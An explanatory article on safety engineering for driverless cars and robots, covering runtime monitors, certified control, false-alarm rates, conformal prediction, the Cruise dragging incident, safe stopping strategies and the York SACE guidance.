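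Waymo paused its Bay Area service that day after cars had already stalled. Before the next storms, it stopped service at 4 am on 23 November because of the forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Keeping cars in the depot guarantees that they won't drive into a flood, however badly their software judges water. It also cancels every trip on dry streets, so an operator can use a pause only when it has a forecast and the danger is unusual.

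### A simple controller behind a complex one

While operating limits keep a car away from expected dangers, a runtime monitor checks during the trip whether the car can still handle its situation. In an arrangement called Simplex, the monitor can transfer control from a complex controller, which may use neural networks, to a simple one that engineers have verified. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) explains how engineers choose when to switch. They define a safe region of states without a collision, and within it a smaller recovery region from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The monitor switches controllers when the system reaches the edge of the recovery region. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

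Suppose that a car's simple controller can only brake. The car is travelling at v = 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes take τ = 0.3 seconds to act and then slow the car at b = 7 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

vτ + v² / (2b)

which comes to 4.5 + 16.1 = 20.6 m. The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the complex controller might accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. Engineers therefore move the switching point back to about 23 m. The car then stops in time whatever the complex controller was about to do.

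On a wet road that halves the car's braking, the switching point should be about 40 m. A monitor that still used 23 m would switch too late, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 39 km/h. The guarantee therefore depends on the road's grip and on an accurate distance to the obstacle, which the simple controller cannot determine on its own.

Engineers could build a monitor with its own perception software, but they can fully verify only small programs. Jackson and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose verification took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. They argue that a monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and still prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. They think a conventional monitor for a driverless car is unlikely to meet all three requirements.

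In snow, for example, a monitor that brakes for a handful of nearby lidar points will brake for snowflakes, while one that brakes only once 10% of the points are close may miss a motorcycle. Software that could reliably tell snowflakes from motorcycles would probably be too complex to verify.

Their alternative, certified control, requires the complex software to prove that it is safe to continue. The software sends the monitor a certificate containing lidar points it has selected from the path ahead. Each point is evidence that a pulse travelled that far without hitting anything, so enough closely spaced points rule out any obstacle above a certain size. Checking the points is easy even when snow makes the right ones hard to select. The lidar signs its measurements electronically so that the driving software cannot send false ones. Jackson and colleagues implemented the method on a race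 car and formally verified the lidar check.

With this method, engineers do not have to trust the driving software, but they still have to trust the lidar. The lidar may miss a glass door because its pulses pass through the glass, and an attacker's laser can cause false measurements that the lidar then signs as genuine. A certificate that the road contains no obstacle would also not prevent a car from driving into a flood.

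### Independent layers and shared perception

Kim and colleagues argue for keeping a robot's safety checks outside the model that controls it. Even a well-trained model can fail in an unfamiliar situation, and if all the safety measures are inside it, nothing else can stop its mistake from reaching the motors. Safety training may also be weakest for catastrophes, because real-world data contain few of them. Engineers can verify and update a separate safety layer without retraining the model.

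The fatal crash in Tempe supports their case. Uber's test car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the NTSB, Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and the factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them.

The factory system could help because it did not depend on Uber's confused classifications. Many proposed safety layers lack that independence. In the design that Kim and colleagues sketch, the monitoring layer gets its information from the robot's own perception, planning and control. If the perception software misses a toddler, a filter meant to keep the robot's arm away from people will not stop the arm.

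Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, give a subtler example in which a robot has to move a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. A safety layer that keeps the arm clear of the pitcher will allow the movement, and the cord will drag the pitcher off the table. They also cite an experiment with CORE, a system that works out safety rules from camera images and enforces them on a walking robot. In 30 trials, its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or putting the boundary in the wrong place, and none from failing to enforce a correct boundary. The sample is small, but it suggests that better enforcement alone would have prevented few of these failures.

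A safety layer's choice of sensors can greatly affect how many errors it catches. Suppose that 70% of a hypothetical robot's dangerous errors start in perception and 30% in planning. A layer that catches 99% of the planning errors but shares the robot's perception still lets through 70.3% of all dangerous errors. If a separate sensor also lets it catch 90% of the perception errors, only 7.3% get through. The same dirt or fog may blind both sensors, which would reduce the improvement.

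Independent safety layers are worth having even when they share the robot's perception, because they stop some bad decisions. However, they do not guarantee a limit on accidents with objects that the robot has missed or misunderstood.

### Why most alarms can be false

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer hazards but usually raises more false alarms. Suppose that a hazard occurs in one minute out of 10,000. The monitor detects 95% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless minutes. Over 10,000 minutes it produces an average of 0.95 real alarms and 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100, false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

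0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

The table shows how this share changes with the monitor and the conditions.

| | Hazardous minutes | Detection | False alarms in harmless minutes | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 8.7% |
| Two independent monitors that must agree | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.01% | 47% |
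| Original monitor in a storm | 1 in 100 | 95% | 1% | 49% |

The last row assumes that the storm makes hazards 100 times as common but doesn't affect the monitor. An alarm is then far more likely to be correct. An operator can therefore make the car respond more strongly to the same alarm when forecasters expect floods. But the frequency of hazards on a street can change without notice, so the right response may change from one week to the next.

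The original monitor raises about 105 false alarms for each real one. Responding to an alarm is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in a real emergency is more than 105 times the harm it causes when nothing is wrong. Slowing down slightly would easily pass this test, but an emergency stop on a freeway might not. Having a person check each alarm would not always work either, because a fleet of 3,000 cars would produce about 30 false alarms a minute, which could keep dozens of remote assistants busy.

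### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

A monitor also needs a measure of how reliable the car's predictions are. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses past prediction errors to calculate a margin of error with a statistical guarantee.

Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers collect 99 past predictions, measure how far each was from the pedestrian's actual position, and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 m, they draw a circle of radius 0.8 m around each new prediction. When the new error is ranked with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the smallest 90 and the pedestrian is inside the circle.

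In general, for n past errors and an acceptable miss rate α, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The guarantee is

probability that the pedestrian is inside the circle ≥ 1 − α

This holds even if the prediction software is poor, because larger past errors produce a larger circle. It requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely.

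The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 90% of predictions are for dry weather and the circle contains the pedestrian in 94% of those, it could contain the pedestrian in only 54% of rainy cases and still reach 90% overall. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for rain if they have enough data from rainy days, but not for a condition they have never recorded.

Changing conditions break the assumption of exchangeability. If an icy pavement doubles every error, the 0.8 m circle covers only the cases where the error used to be below 0.4 m, which may be half of them. The same problem arises when people cross more boldly because they have learned that the cars give way. In a warehouse, the manager can keep the routes and working rules fixed and remeasure the errors after any change.

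In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method that adjusts the margin as the system runs. After each prediction, it changes the miss rate used to calculate the next circle:

next rate = current rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

Here a miss counts as 1 and a success as 0. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the rate by 0.9 percentage points, which usually widens the circle, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. The long-run share of misses approaches 10% however the data change. Over 10,000 predictions, the share must lie between about 9% and 11%.

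This guarantee covers the long run, but a car may hit a pedestrian after one bad prediction. The method reacts only to misses that have already happened. After about a dozen misses in a row, the circle would cover every possible position, and a car required to stay outside it would have to stop.

### When stopping creates danger

The right minimal risk condition for a car depends on what has just happened. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical causes and published the findings in January 2024.

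According to Exponent, the car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It was programmed to respond by pulling over out of traffic, so the car dragged the pedestrian underneath it for about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time, but the software did not correctly identify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

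After a minor side impact, pulling over is often the right choice, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash. But the choice also depends on the chance that someone is under the car. If driving over a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should stay where it is whenever that chance exceeds 0.1%. Software that has lost track of a pedestrian may put the chance at zero. A fixed rule to stay put after any impact that might involve a person would be safer in that case, since it would not rely on the perception that had just failed.

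Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that its cars would remain stationary in certain crashes. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have about two to 20 such collisions a year.

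Pulling over also requires working sensors, steering and a safe place to go, and the emergency that makes a car stop can also make the nearest stopping place dangerous. Knudsen's car in Atlanta pulled over for safety in a flooded car park. In San Francisco's November storm, another Waymo car stopped in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

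Robots that handle objects may have to finish part of a task before they can stop safely. Tsai and colleagues use the example of a household robot that receives a new instruction while carrying a hot drink. Cancelling the task would leave the robot holding the drink, so it has to put the drink down securely first. If a monitor intervenes only after the robot has lost its balance, there may be no safe action left, so the monitor has to check in advance that the robot can still stop safely.

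Developers can estimate how much risk emergency stops add. Suppose a car makes one every 1,000 miles. If one stop in 100,000 injures someone, the stops add 0.01 injury crashes per million miles, which is small compared with Waymo's current overall rate of 0.67. If one stop in 1,000 injures someone, they add one injury crash per million miles, which is more than that overall rate. The harm per stop depends on the road, the traffic and the reason for stopping, so a figure from quiet streets would not apply to freeways or flooded roads.

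### What the York guidance asks developers to show

SACE, the University of York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, divides operation outside the stated conditions into planned periods when a person takes control and unplanned departures, such as when a robotaxi encounters a flood. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage.

Developers have to show that the system, when operating inside the limits, sufficiently reduces the risk in every identified hazardous situation. They also need evidence that the stated conditions are adequate and the list of hazardous situations is complete enough. The guidance sets out five tasks for operation outside the limits. Developers assess how the system would behave there, show that it recognises the boundary, and show that it can cross the boundary safely in both directions. They then define and validate a strategy for minimising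 risk, and demonstrate that the system achieves it.

Waymo's flood incidents show why detecting a hazard and responding to it safely need separate evidence. The car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep but had no adequate response. Knudsen's car attempted a reasonable response and ended up in more water. A test of flood detection alone would not have revealed either problem.

The guidance does not set an acceptable level of risk. Developers have to write their own definition of "sufficiently safe", which Hawkins and colleagues describe as potentially very difficult. The guidance also covers only work done before a system enters service, and it concentrates on one system at a time. A developer could complete all five tasks for a single robotaxi without examining what happens when a hundred of them stop in the same city, as happened in Wuhan.
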